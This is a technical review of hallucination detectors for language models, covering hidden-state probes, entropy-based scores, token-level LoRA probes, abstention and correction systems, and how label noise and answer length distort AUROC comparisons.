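In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early probe, SAPLMA, on statements that the model read rather than wrote. They built most of the statements from tables of facts, and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The 6,084 statements cover six topics, and about half are false. SAPLMA uses a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of the logistic formula.

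Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't memorize facts about the test topic. The probe on the best layer labelled 71% of the statements correctly for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. Asking OPT whether each statement was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was 54% accurate.

The probe did worse on text that the model itself had written. The researchers had OPT write 245 factual sentences, which three people checked by web search. The probe's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer, and its accuracy was at most 64%. Its scores were too high, so it classified about 70% of the sentences as true when fewer than half were. Using some of the labelled sentences to choose a stricter cut-off raised the accuracy to 71%.

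These results are for OPT and Llama 2, which are both long out of date. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) give newer figures for SAPLMA in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, where they compare it and other methods with their own. They trained SAPLMA on question-answering data for four open-weight models, including two from the Qwen3 family. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.87 on TriviaQA and 0.74 to 0.79 on Natural Questions.

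### Learning without correctness labels

Labelling answers as correct or incorrect requires either a reference answer for each question or people to check the facts. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) replaced the correctness label with semantic entropy, which requires neither. For each training question, the researchers saved a hidden state from the model's most likely answer and computed the semantic entropy from ten more sampled answers.

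A logistic probe needs two classes, so Kossen and colleagues divide the training questions into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group. They choose the boundary that minimizes the total squared distance between each question's entropy and its group's average. If four questions have entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the boundary falls between 0.2 and 1.6. The probe then learns to predict the group from the saved hidden state, so it can classify a new question without further samples.

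On the kinds of questions used in training, semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels. Average AUROC differences ranged from 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probes to 2.8 points in favour of the semantic entropy probes. On unfamiliar question sets, the semantic entropy probes did better in all six comparisons, by 2 to 11 points. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers. They also share its main weakness, because a question that the model always answers with the same falsehood falls into the low-entropy group.

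The study's "long" answers are single sentences of about 100 characters, and its models date from 2023 and 2024.

*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MIND, a method that makes its labels from Wikipedia. It cuts an article off just before a randomly chosen entity and has the model continue. Suppose an article on Marrow contains the sentence "She was born in Leeds in 1871", and the cut comes before "Leeds". The label is 0 if the model continues with "Leeds", and 1 if it writes "Bradford in 1871" and "Leeds" doesn't appear anywhere in its sentence.

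This automatic labeling provides thousands of examples without human work, but some of the labels will be wrong. If the model continues "She was born in" with "1871, the daughter of a printer", the continuation would count as a hallucination even if it were true. In a trial with 5,000 training and 5,000 test continuations from Llama-2-13B-chat, a classifier that used the hidden state of the last token at the last layer predicted 71% of the automatic labels correctly. The procedure also works only for text that continues an encyclopedia article. When Li and colleagues included MIND in their benchmark, they trained its classifier on their own correctness labels instead, so it lost the advantage of not needing such labels.

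Some methods do without training altogether. *INSIDE*, a 2024 paper, introduced one called EigenScore, which compares several sampled answers, as semantic entropy does, but uses the model's internal vectors instead of an entailment model. As *INSIDE* (2024) describes it, the method takes one vector for each answer and computes their covariance matrix C, which records how the vectors differ from one another. The score is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant:

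EigenScore = log det C = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λₖ

The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ measure the spread of the vectors in k independent directions. If there were only two directions, with eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.1, the score would be −4.6. More scattered answers with eigenvalues of 2 and 1 would score 0.69. (Identical answers have eigenvalues of 0, whose logarithm is undefined, so the software has to add a small constant.)

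EigenScore needs no training, but it still requires sampling several answers, and it should also miss errors that appear in every sample. *D-Score* (2026) tries to avoid both training and sampling by using the path that the hidden states follow during a single pass through the model.

### Where in the answer the signal is

Most early probes use the hidden state at the last token of an answer, which works well if the answer is just "1874". But chat models tend to write longer answers, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", where the last token may have little to do with whether Hartford is right.

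In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes at every layer and token with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered without a length limit or examples to imitate. The researchers then used a language model to find the "exact answer tokens", which are the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. In the Connecticut example, these are the tokens of "Hartford".

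The signal was strong at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. It weakened as the answer began, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again, less strongly, near the end. These are the AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B:

| Token the probe reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, mathematics | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, mathematics |
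|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The gain was as large as 0.18 for Mistral on mathematics but only 0.02 for Llama 3 on TriviaQA. Choosing the right token also helped other detectors. One based on Mistral's lowest-scoring token improved from 0.63 to 0.75 on TriviaQA when Orgad and colleagues applied it only to the exact answer. But finding those tokens takes another call to a language model, which adds some computation to the probe.

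Averaging the hidden states over all tokens avoids having to find the right one, but it dilutes the signal. For a logistic probe, the effect is easy to calculate, because the score of an average is the average of the scores:

w · h̄ = (1/n) × Σ (w · hₜ)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that a false year raises w · h by two standard deviations at "74" and has no effect at any other token. Averaging divides this difference by n. If the random variation at each token is independent, it shrinks too, but only by the square root of n. The separation between false and true answers is therefore 2/√n standard deviations. Assuming normally distributed scores, AUROC follows from the separation:

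| Tokens averaged | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

Averaging real hidden states does less harm than this on short text, because later tokens' states include information from earlier tokens. In Su and colleagues' trial, averaging over all tokens at the last layer gave an accuracy of 70%, almost the same as using the last token alone. Averaging should do more harm on longer text, where more of the tokens deal with other things.

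A biography makes many claims, so averaging its hidden states mixes information about true and false ones. Using only the last token's state doesn't solve this, because that state may still contain information about several earlier sentences. Azaria and Mitchell anticipated the problem and suggested subtracting the activations saved after the previous statement from the current ones, but they didn't test the idea. Scoring each token separately also avoids averaging.

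### Does a probe read truth?

A successful probe may have found something like the model's estimate of whether a statement is true. It may instead have found how familiar the model is with the subject, or a feature of the dataset that happens to correlate with the labels. Only the first would be likely to work on any topic.

Azaria and Mitchell give a reason to expect a model to represent whether a sentence is true. A model has to predict what comes next, and a false sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to be followed by a correction than a true one. Tracking truth should therefore help the model predict. Their tests on new topics fit this idea, but almost all of their sentences had the same simple affirmative form.

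In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe for LLaMA-30B and tested it on negated statements. The probes correctly labelled 81% to 83% of a set of scientific facts they had not trained on. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

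If adding "doesn't" had not changed the probes' outputs, they would have misclassified most of the statements they got right before negation, and accuracy should have fallen to about 18%. It fell less than that, so the negation had some effect, but the probes can't have been detecting truth in general. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had picked up some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements.

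More varied training data may help. Orgad and colleagues cite *Truth is Universal* (2024) as evidence that training on diverse datasets helps probes generalize. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that adding more negations would probably produce better probes, but they object that the labels alone still wouldn't determine whether a probe learns to detect truth or something else that matches the labels equally well.

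A yes-or-no label also works poorly for questions that a model has no information about. If the model has never read about Marrow, there may be no judgement about 1874 for a probe to find. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions and proposes one with more than two classes.

### Familiarity with the subject

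Probes can predict errors from the hidden state at the end of the question, before there is an answer to be true or false, which is evidence that they detect the model's familiarity with the subject. Orgad and colleagues' probes reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82 at this position in their main tests, and Kossen and colleagues could likewise predict semantic entropy before the model had written a token. A probe at this position can predict that the model will probably get Marrow's birth year wrong, but it has to give 1874 and 1871 the same score because the model hasn't written either one yet.

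In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe had been trained without passages, but its predicted chance of high entropy also fell, from around 0.9 for most questions. So the probe was responding to how certain the model was and not just to the topic or wording of the question, although a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

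Familiarity can't be the whole explanation for probes that read the answer itself. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe pick the one it rated most likely to be correct. A probe that measured only how well the model knew the subject would rate all 30 alike. Instead, its choices improved Mistral's accuracy on all three tasks tested, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions. The gains were large even where the model usually gave a wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. (Some of the gain in that group is built in, since any method that avoids the usual answer will do better there.)

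Probes nonetheless seem to detect uncertainty better than confident error. Orgad and colleagues trained separate probes to identify different patterns in a model's repeated answers to a TriviaQA question. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

### Features of the dataset

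A probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes did surprisingly well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even with hidden states from early layers. Many of these questions ask for a yes or a no, which leaves few possible meanings and keeps semantic entropy low. The probes could probably do well just by recognizing this type of question.

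The same concern applies to *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026), which reports AUROCs of up to 0.99 for a complex probe on TriviaQA and HaluEval, a collection of labelled question-and-answer pairs. In its version of TriviaQA, the correct answers come from the answer key, and a small model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the wrong ones. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which supplied the hidden states, only read these answers. A probe could do well on such data by distinguishing answer-key text from model-written text, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a model's own errors.

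Testing a probe on a different dataset is a good way to expose such shortcuts. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely beat a score that needs no training and is computed from the model's output for the exact answer tokens. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general representation of truth, because the reported results couldn't fall below 0.5. The researchers reported 1 − AUROC whenever it was larger, so that a probe with its scores reversed would also count.

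The probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of truthfulness, each tied to a kind of task. If so, a probe trained on trivia might work for Marrow's birth year but not for a calculation.

Yao and colleagues found that a probe's performance can drop steeply even when it is trained on some sets of factual questions and tested on another. When they trained SAPLMA on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions and tested it on BioASQ, its AUROC was 0.55 to 0.64 across their four models, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 when they trained it on BioASQ.

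They suspected that the hidden state of an answer contains a lot of information about the question, which changes from one field to the next. Their remedy is to remove the part of the answer's hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's:

v = h_A − ((h_A · h_Q) / (h_Q · h_Q)) × h_Q

Let h_A be the hidden state at the last token of the answer and h_Q the one at the last token of the question. The vector v is h_A with its component along h_Q removed. For example, if h_Q is (1, 0) and h_A is (3, 2), then v is (0, 2). A probe that read only v scored 0.72 to 0.78 on BioASQ without being trained on it, two or three points below its score after training on BioASQ.

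Much of what an ordinary probe learns seems specific to the dataset, but a signal that works on biomedical questions remains after the subtraction. The comparison doesn't cleanly test the subtraction, because the new probe also selects layers and individual hidden-state values differently from SAPLMA, and each figure comes from a single training run.

Yao and colleagues found that adding the question's hidden state to the probe's input raised its AUROC on BioASQ to between 0.81 and 0.86 when they trained the probe on that dataset, but lowered it to between 0.65 and 0.74 when they didn't. Information about the question is therefore worth including only if the probe will be used on the same kind of questions it was trained on.

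## Probing long answers token by token

A probe can read the hidden state of every token and give each token its own risk score, instead of reducing the text to one hidden state. In Marrow's biography, the scores should stay low for most of the text and rise at "74" and "Linnean Medal".

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes to mark unsupported passages in summaries and other texts that a model writes from a supplied source. The probes worked well on the task they were trained for, but poorly on other tasks. Probes trained on errors that people had inserted into a text also did poorly on errors that models make themselves. Obeso and colleagues extended the approach to factual errors in long answers, where there is no source text to compare against.

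### Labelling entities by web search

To train such a probe, researchers need to know which tokens are false. Checking claims doesn't identify these tokens, because splitting a text into claims rewrites it. For example, the claim "Ilse Marrow was born in 1874" doesn't appear word for word in her biography, which says "She was born in Leeds in 1874 and studied in Edinburgh". If researchers label entities such as "1874" instead, each label applies directly to the entity's tokens.

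Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact and wrote about ten times as many prompts of their own, which they call LongFact++. These cover specialized topics, biographies, landmark US court cases and research questions that ask for references. In every prompt, they also asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so the answers probably contain more errors than ordinary ones.

Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. An entity had to be right in its context, so "Edinburgh" would count as false if Marrow had studied in Glasgow. When Claude couldn't trace an error to one name or date, it sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The median entity was five tokens long, but about one in ten had 13 or more.

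Claude occasionally checked statements that the answer didn't contain, so the researchers discarded every entity that didn't match the text word for word. They trained the probes for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, on about 22,000 long answers by five models and on 3,000 short ones. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the long ones.

### Training on the highest score in an entity

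The probe applies the logistic formula from the previous section to each token's hidden state, at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The obvious way to train it is to label every token of a false entity 1 and every other token 0. But in "1874", the "18" is correct, and this labelling would teach the probe to flag it anyway. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ kᵢ × CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

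The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over entities. Here pᵢ is the score of token i, yᵢ and yₛ are the labels of token i and entity s, and CE is the loss for a single item, as in the previous section. The maximum is the highest score of any token in the entity. The weight kᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for all others, because most tokens don't belong to any entity.

Suppose the probe scores the first token of a year 0.1 and the second 0.9. Without the weights, the losses are:

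| Entity | Token-by-token loss | Span-maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| "1874" (false) | 2.41 | 0.11 |
| "1871" (true) | 2.41 | 2.30 |

The token-by-token loss penalizes the probe for giving "18" a low score in the false year. The span-maximum loss requires only one token in a false entity to score high, but every token in a true entity to score low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later concentrates on the most informative ones.

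### Linear probes and adapters

Obeso and colleagues tested two kinds of probe. A linear probe reads the hidden states as they are. A LoRA probe also changes how the model computes them, using low-rank adapters, which add a small correction to the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

W is one of the model's original matrices, and B and A are much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a rank of 16 contain about 131,000 together. B and A are trained along with the probe so that errors become easier to detect from the hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B, this training took less than two hours on one GPU.

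Changing the hidden states also changes what the model writes. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty to the loss. One version rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Another, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's token probabilities move from those of the original. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Probe | AUROC on LongFact | Win rate against the original model | Score on MMLU, a knowledge exam |
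|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, weak text-prediction penalty | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, stronger KL penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

Most published LoRA results use the weak penalty, which leaves the model clearly worse at ordinary tasks. The KL penalty avoids this damage and lowers AUROC by only 0.004, so the damage isn't a serious objection to the method.

Some weakly penalized adapters made the models more cautious, although the researchers' evidence for this is only anecdotal. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B confidently named the wrong referee. With adapters, it also named a wrong referee but added that it couldn't confirm the answer.

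### From trivia to long answers

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with entropy and semantic entropy on TriviaQA, LongFact and HealthBench, a set of medical questions that they didn't use for training. On TriviaQA, they scored only the entity that answers the question. On the other two, they scored every labelled entity. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and detector | TriviaQA (short) | LongFact (long) | HealthBench (long) |
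|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA probe | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, entropy | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, LoRA probe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

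Every detector does worse on long answers. Between TriviaQA's short answers and LongFact's long ones, scores fall by 0.10 to 0.20 for entropy and semantic entropy, and by 0.06 to 0.08 for the probes. Part of the drop occurs because TriviaQA has no borderline questions.

For short answers from the 8B model, plain entropy scores 0.94 without any training, and the linear probe scores 0.92. At a 10% false-positive rate, entropy catches 86% of the wrong answers and the linear probe catches 76%. With the 70B model, the linear probe does much better than entropy. The LoRA probe beats both methods, but a user who only needs to check short answers from a small model may gain little from a linear probe.

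Entropy probably does so much worse on long text because a long answer can continue in many true ways. After "She wrote", the model could name a handbook, a set of letters or an article, and entropy would be high even if Marrow had written all of them. A trivia question usually has only one correct answer. Averaging can't explain the difference, because the researchers used the highest entropy in each entity.

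Their version of semantic entropy has the same problem. It samples ten continuations from the point just before the entity, has GPT-4.1 group them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. The method that Farquhar and colleagues developed for paragraphs instead asks a separate question about each claim, so the 0.71 on LongFact is weak evidence of how well that method works.

The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, unlike SAPLMA, which lost much of its accuracy on biomedical questions it wasn't trained on. But LongFact++ includes many medical topics, so HealthBench is new to the probes mainly in how its questions are phrased.

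MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is a harder test of generalization. Each solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens. The probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88, even though they had learned only to detect false entities. Semantic entropy matched the linear probe on the 8B model, at 0.85, but scored lower than it on the 70B model.

Three smaller or mid-sized models from other families gave similar results on LongFact. With 2,000 labelled answers per model, or about $1,400 of labelling, LoRA probes reached 0.87 to 0.89 and linear probes 0.82 to 0.85.

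### How much of the drop is label noise

The labels for TriviaQA come from known answers, while those for long text depend on what Claude found on the web. To test the long-text labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 entities, and the person agreed with Claude on 84%. They also planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

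Whenever Claude marked a planted error as an entity, it labelled it false. The errors it missed were ones it hadn't marked, and they matter less than they seem to because the AUROC covers only marked entities. Claude's false alarms do affect the AUROC, because even a perfect detector would be scored as missing errors when it rated those true entities as true.

If the mislabelled entities get the same scores as other true ones, the effect is

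measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − c) × (real AUROC − 0.5)

where c is the share of entities labelled false that are really true. Suppose half of the marked entities are really false. With a false-alarm rate of 15.8%, c is then about 14%, and a perfect detector would score only 0.93. Correcting the results for the 70B model gives:

| Detector | TriviaQA | LongFact, measured | LongFact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
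| Entropy | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| LoRA probe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

On these assumptions, label noise explains most of the LoRA probe's drop but only about a third of semantic entropy's.

These assumptions may be wrong, though. If only a fifth of the marked entities are really false, a perfect detector would score 0.81, which is lower than the LoRA probe's measured score. Either Claude made fewer mistakes on real answers than assumed, or the probe learned to reproduce Claude's mistakes. It could easily have learned them, since Claude also labelled its training data. True but obscure details are hard to verify, so Claude would often label them as hallucinations, and a probe that reacts to unfamiliar subjects would flag them too. If the probe does reproduce Claude's mistakes, the measured AUROC is too high.

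When the more capable Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the probes' AUROC rose by only about 0.01. This suggests the results don't depend much on which model labelled the answers, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

### Token probabilities on human-checked labels

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset that allows a check against labels from a different source. It uses 157 ChatGPT biographies for which FActScore already provides atomic facts labelled true or false. GPT-4o mapped these labels back onto the original text, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. For example, in the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is true and the place is false.

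The dataset has 18,785 entities, of which 15% are hallucinated. Its definition of an entity is much broader than Obeso and colleagues' and covers every meaningful unit of text. Even words like "he" and "on" count as entities and are labeled true.

Yeh and colleagues tested five scores based on token probabilities. The table shows the results with Llama-3-8B, with precision and recall at the cut-off that gives the best F1:

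| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| Log-probability weighted by relevance | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

At its best cut-off, claim-conditioned probability flags nearly everything, so its precision equals the share of entities that are hallucinated. Duan and colleagues' relevance weighting has a different weakness on names. The similarity model detects little change in meaning when only "Santa" or only "Cruz" is removed from a sentence about Santa Cruz, so both tokens get little weight.

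Focus does best. It scores only keywords and gives all other words a score of 0. Each keyword also takes on some of the uncertainty of earlier words:

score of token i = hᵢ + 0.9 × Σ aᵢⱼ × (score of token j)

Here hᵢ combines the token's log-probability and entropy, adjusted for how common the word is, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to the earlier token j. If the model was unsure about "Ukrainian club", the name of a club later in the sentence also gets a higher score. Part of Focus's lead on this dataset comes from easy cases, since words such as "on" are rarely false. It raised many false alarms on names and dates.

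Yeh and colleagues also found that errors become more common towards the end of a sentence. Of the first six words, 9% were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Token probabilities are lower at the start, when many openings are possible, and rise as the sentence goes on. The log-probability score therefore raised false alarms early in the sentence and missed errors late in it.

The choice among 17 models made less difference than the choice of score, and larger models were rarely much better. All of the models were run on ChatGPT's text instead of their own, which may have lowered the results. Token probabilities do poorly on long text with both sets of labels, so Claude's labelling mistakes are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results. Yeh and colleagues suggest using hidden states as well.

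### Training on short or long answers

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, because TriviaQA comes with an answer key. Obeso and colleagues tested whether linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B would work on long text if trained on trivia alone. On long text, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the trivia-trained probes on trivia.

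One plausible reason is that a trivia probe can succeed by recognizing questions that are hard for the model, since question difficulty almost determines the label when borderline questions are left out. In Marrow's biography, the true and false entities all answer the same request, so the probe has to use the entity itself to separate "Leeds" from "1874". A probe that can do this should also work on trivia. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

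### Newer probes

*Simple Factuality Probes* (2025) applies probes to long answers from open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. It reports that the probes use up to 100 times less computation than methods that sample many answers.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, reused the labelled data of Obeso and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced the logistic formula with a small neural network. AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but recall at a 10% false-positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. The study is weak evidence because, for each probe, its results table gives the same figure for AUROC and accuracy to four decimal places. These are different measures, so one column is probably a copying error.

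*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) provides better evidence for adapters, though for a different kind of error. The paper studies AI agents that call software tools, for example to book a flight, and sometimes fill in a date the user never gave. Such a date is unsupported even if it happens to be the one the user wanted. With Qwen3-4B, a LoRA adapter had an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.782 for a linear probe. On a separate set of real-world tools, the adapter had an AUROC of 0.925 and the probe 0.616.

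The comparison isn't exact, because the adapter's test also included calls to the wrong tool. But most of the gain seems to come from changing the hidden states, since a linear probe that read the adapter's hidden states instead of the original ones reached 0.915 on the separate set. With a Llama-based model, the adapter scored only 0.649 on that set and the linear probe 0.514. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh run the adapter alongside the unchanged original model, which protects the model's output without a penalty but requires extra computation.

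### Stopping when the risk is high

Even the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues detect only about 70% of the false entities in long answers at a 10% false-positive rate. The researchers consider this too unreliable for practical use, and they show the drawbacks of acting on the scores automatically.

They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the model and replied "I don't know". For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28% to 50%, but it answered only 19% of the questions instead of 76%. Multiplying the published rates gives the number of answers per 1,000 questions:

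| Model | Correct, without probe | Correct, with probe | Wrong, without probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

The probe removes 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the correct ones. That might be worthwhile where a wrong answer does serious harm, but most users would probably not accept it from a general-purpose assistant.

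Stopping at the first alarm would be even worse for long answers, because a long answer without errors would usually trigger at least one false alarm.

### Correcting the text instead

A system can also use an alarm to make the model reconsider one entity before continuing. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built such a system at the AI company Goodfire for Gemma-3-12B, using LongFact++ prompts. One probe finds where each entity begins and ends, and another uses the hidden states across the whole entity to estimate the chance that it is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the training labels for both probes, using web search to check the entities.

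When the second probe flags an entity, Gemma reviews it in a separate context and keeps, withdraws or corrects it. If the probe flagged "1874", Gemma might change the year or write that it isn't sure when Marrow was born. The system can insert this revision into the biography before Gemma continues.

Prasad and colleagues also used probes to train Gemma to make better corrections. Two more probes estimate whether a withdrawal or a correction has fixed the error, and reinforcement learning rewards Gemma when these probes give a high score. Using the probes costs about 90 times less per correction than having Gemini grade it. During training, the probes take the hidden states of the original Gemma as input, not those of the version being trained, which probably makes it harder for training to raise the scores merely by altering the hidden states.

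The full system, which generates 32 possible corrections and keeps the one the probes rate best, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer errors in the first place and 13 from fixing flagged ones. The remaining 35 came from Gemma making fewer errors in what it wrote after the corrections were inserted into the text.

When the corrections stayed outside the text, the reduction was 31%. Without extra training, the original Gemma achieved about the same reduction with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections, so someone who can train probes but not the model can get roughly half of the benefit. The reduction doesn't mean that Gemma's knowledge improved, because withdrawing a false statement counts as a success even if the right answer is never given.

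## How answer length distorts detector scores

To compute an AUROC, researchers need a risk score and a true-or-false label for every answer. For short questions, a program usually produces the label by comparing the model's answer with an answer key. If the program errs at random, every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5. But if both the program's errors and the detector's scores depend on answer length, the AUROC shifts in one direction, and a useless detector can look good. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues call this a mutual bias in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) and show that it affects published comparisons of detectors.

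### Word overlap penalizes long answers

Many studies label answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap from 2004 that was designed for summaries. The version called ROUGE-L counts the words that the answer and the key share in the same order:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the key

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer counts as correct if its F1 reaches a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5. When the reference answer is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, F1 is 2/(n + 1), so it depends only on length. "She was born in 1871" has five words and scores 0.33. "Ilse Marrow was born in 1871" has six and scores 0.29, so it counts as wrong at a cut-off of 0.3.

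Suppose a model gives these four answers, and a "detector" simply uses the number of words as its risk score:

| Answer | Words (risk score) | Really | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at a cut-off of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1871" | 1 | true | 1.00 | correct |
| "1874" | 1 | false | 0.00 | wrong |
| "Ilse Marrow was born in 1871" | 6 | true | 0.29 | wrong |
| "Ilse Marrow was born in 1874" | 6 | false | 0.00 | wrong |

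Length is unrelated to truth in this example, so word count has an AUROC of 0.5 with the right labels. The ROUGE labels mark one answer correct and three wrong. The answer marked correct has the same word count as one of the wrong answers and a lower count than the other two. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 2.5/3, or 0.83. A score that falls with length would get 0.17.

Random labelling errors are less harmful. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, the analysis by Santilli and colleagues gives a more general form of the label-noise formula from the previous section:

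measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (real AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Both detectors look worse than they are, but the better one still ranks higher. The ranking can reverse if the labelling errors and the detectors' scores both depend on answer length. For example, this favours sequence probability, whose risk score rises with every extra token, over scores that don't grow with length.

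### How much the labelling rule matters

Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with seven labelling rules, using four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). The detectors included sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and probes. Some labelling rules counted shared words and others compared embeddings. Two used a language model as the judge, either Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to compare the answer with the key, or AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree.

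Changing only the labelling rule reordered the detectors. Sequence probability, perplexity and the probes moved the most. When word overlap or embeddings set the labels, counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with the detectors, but these counts came last when the two judges set the labels.

To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had four people compare 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B with the answer key. The two judges agreed best with the people. ROUGE-L's F1 favoured short answers. Its agreement with people depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied from one set of questions to another.

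ROUGE-L's recall avoids the length problem because it divides by the length of the key, not the answer. But a model can inflate its recall by hedging. For example, the answer "1869, 1871 or 1874" gets full recall if the key is any one of those years.

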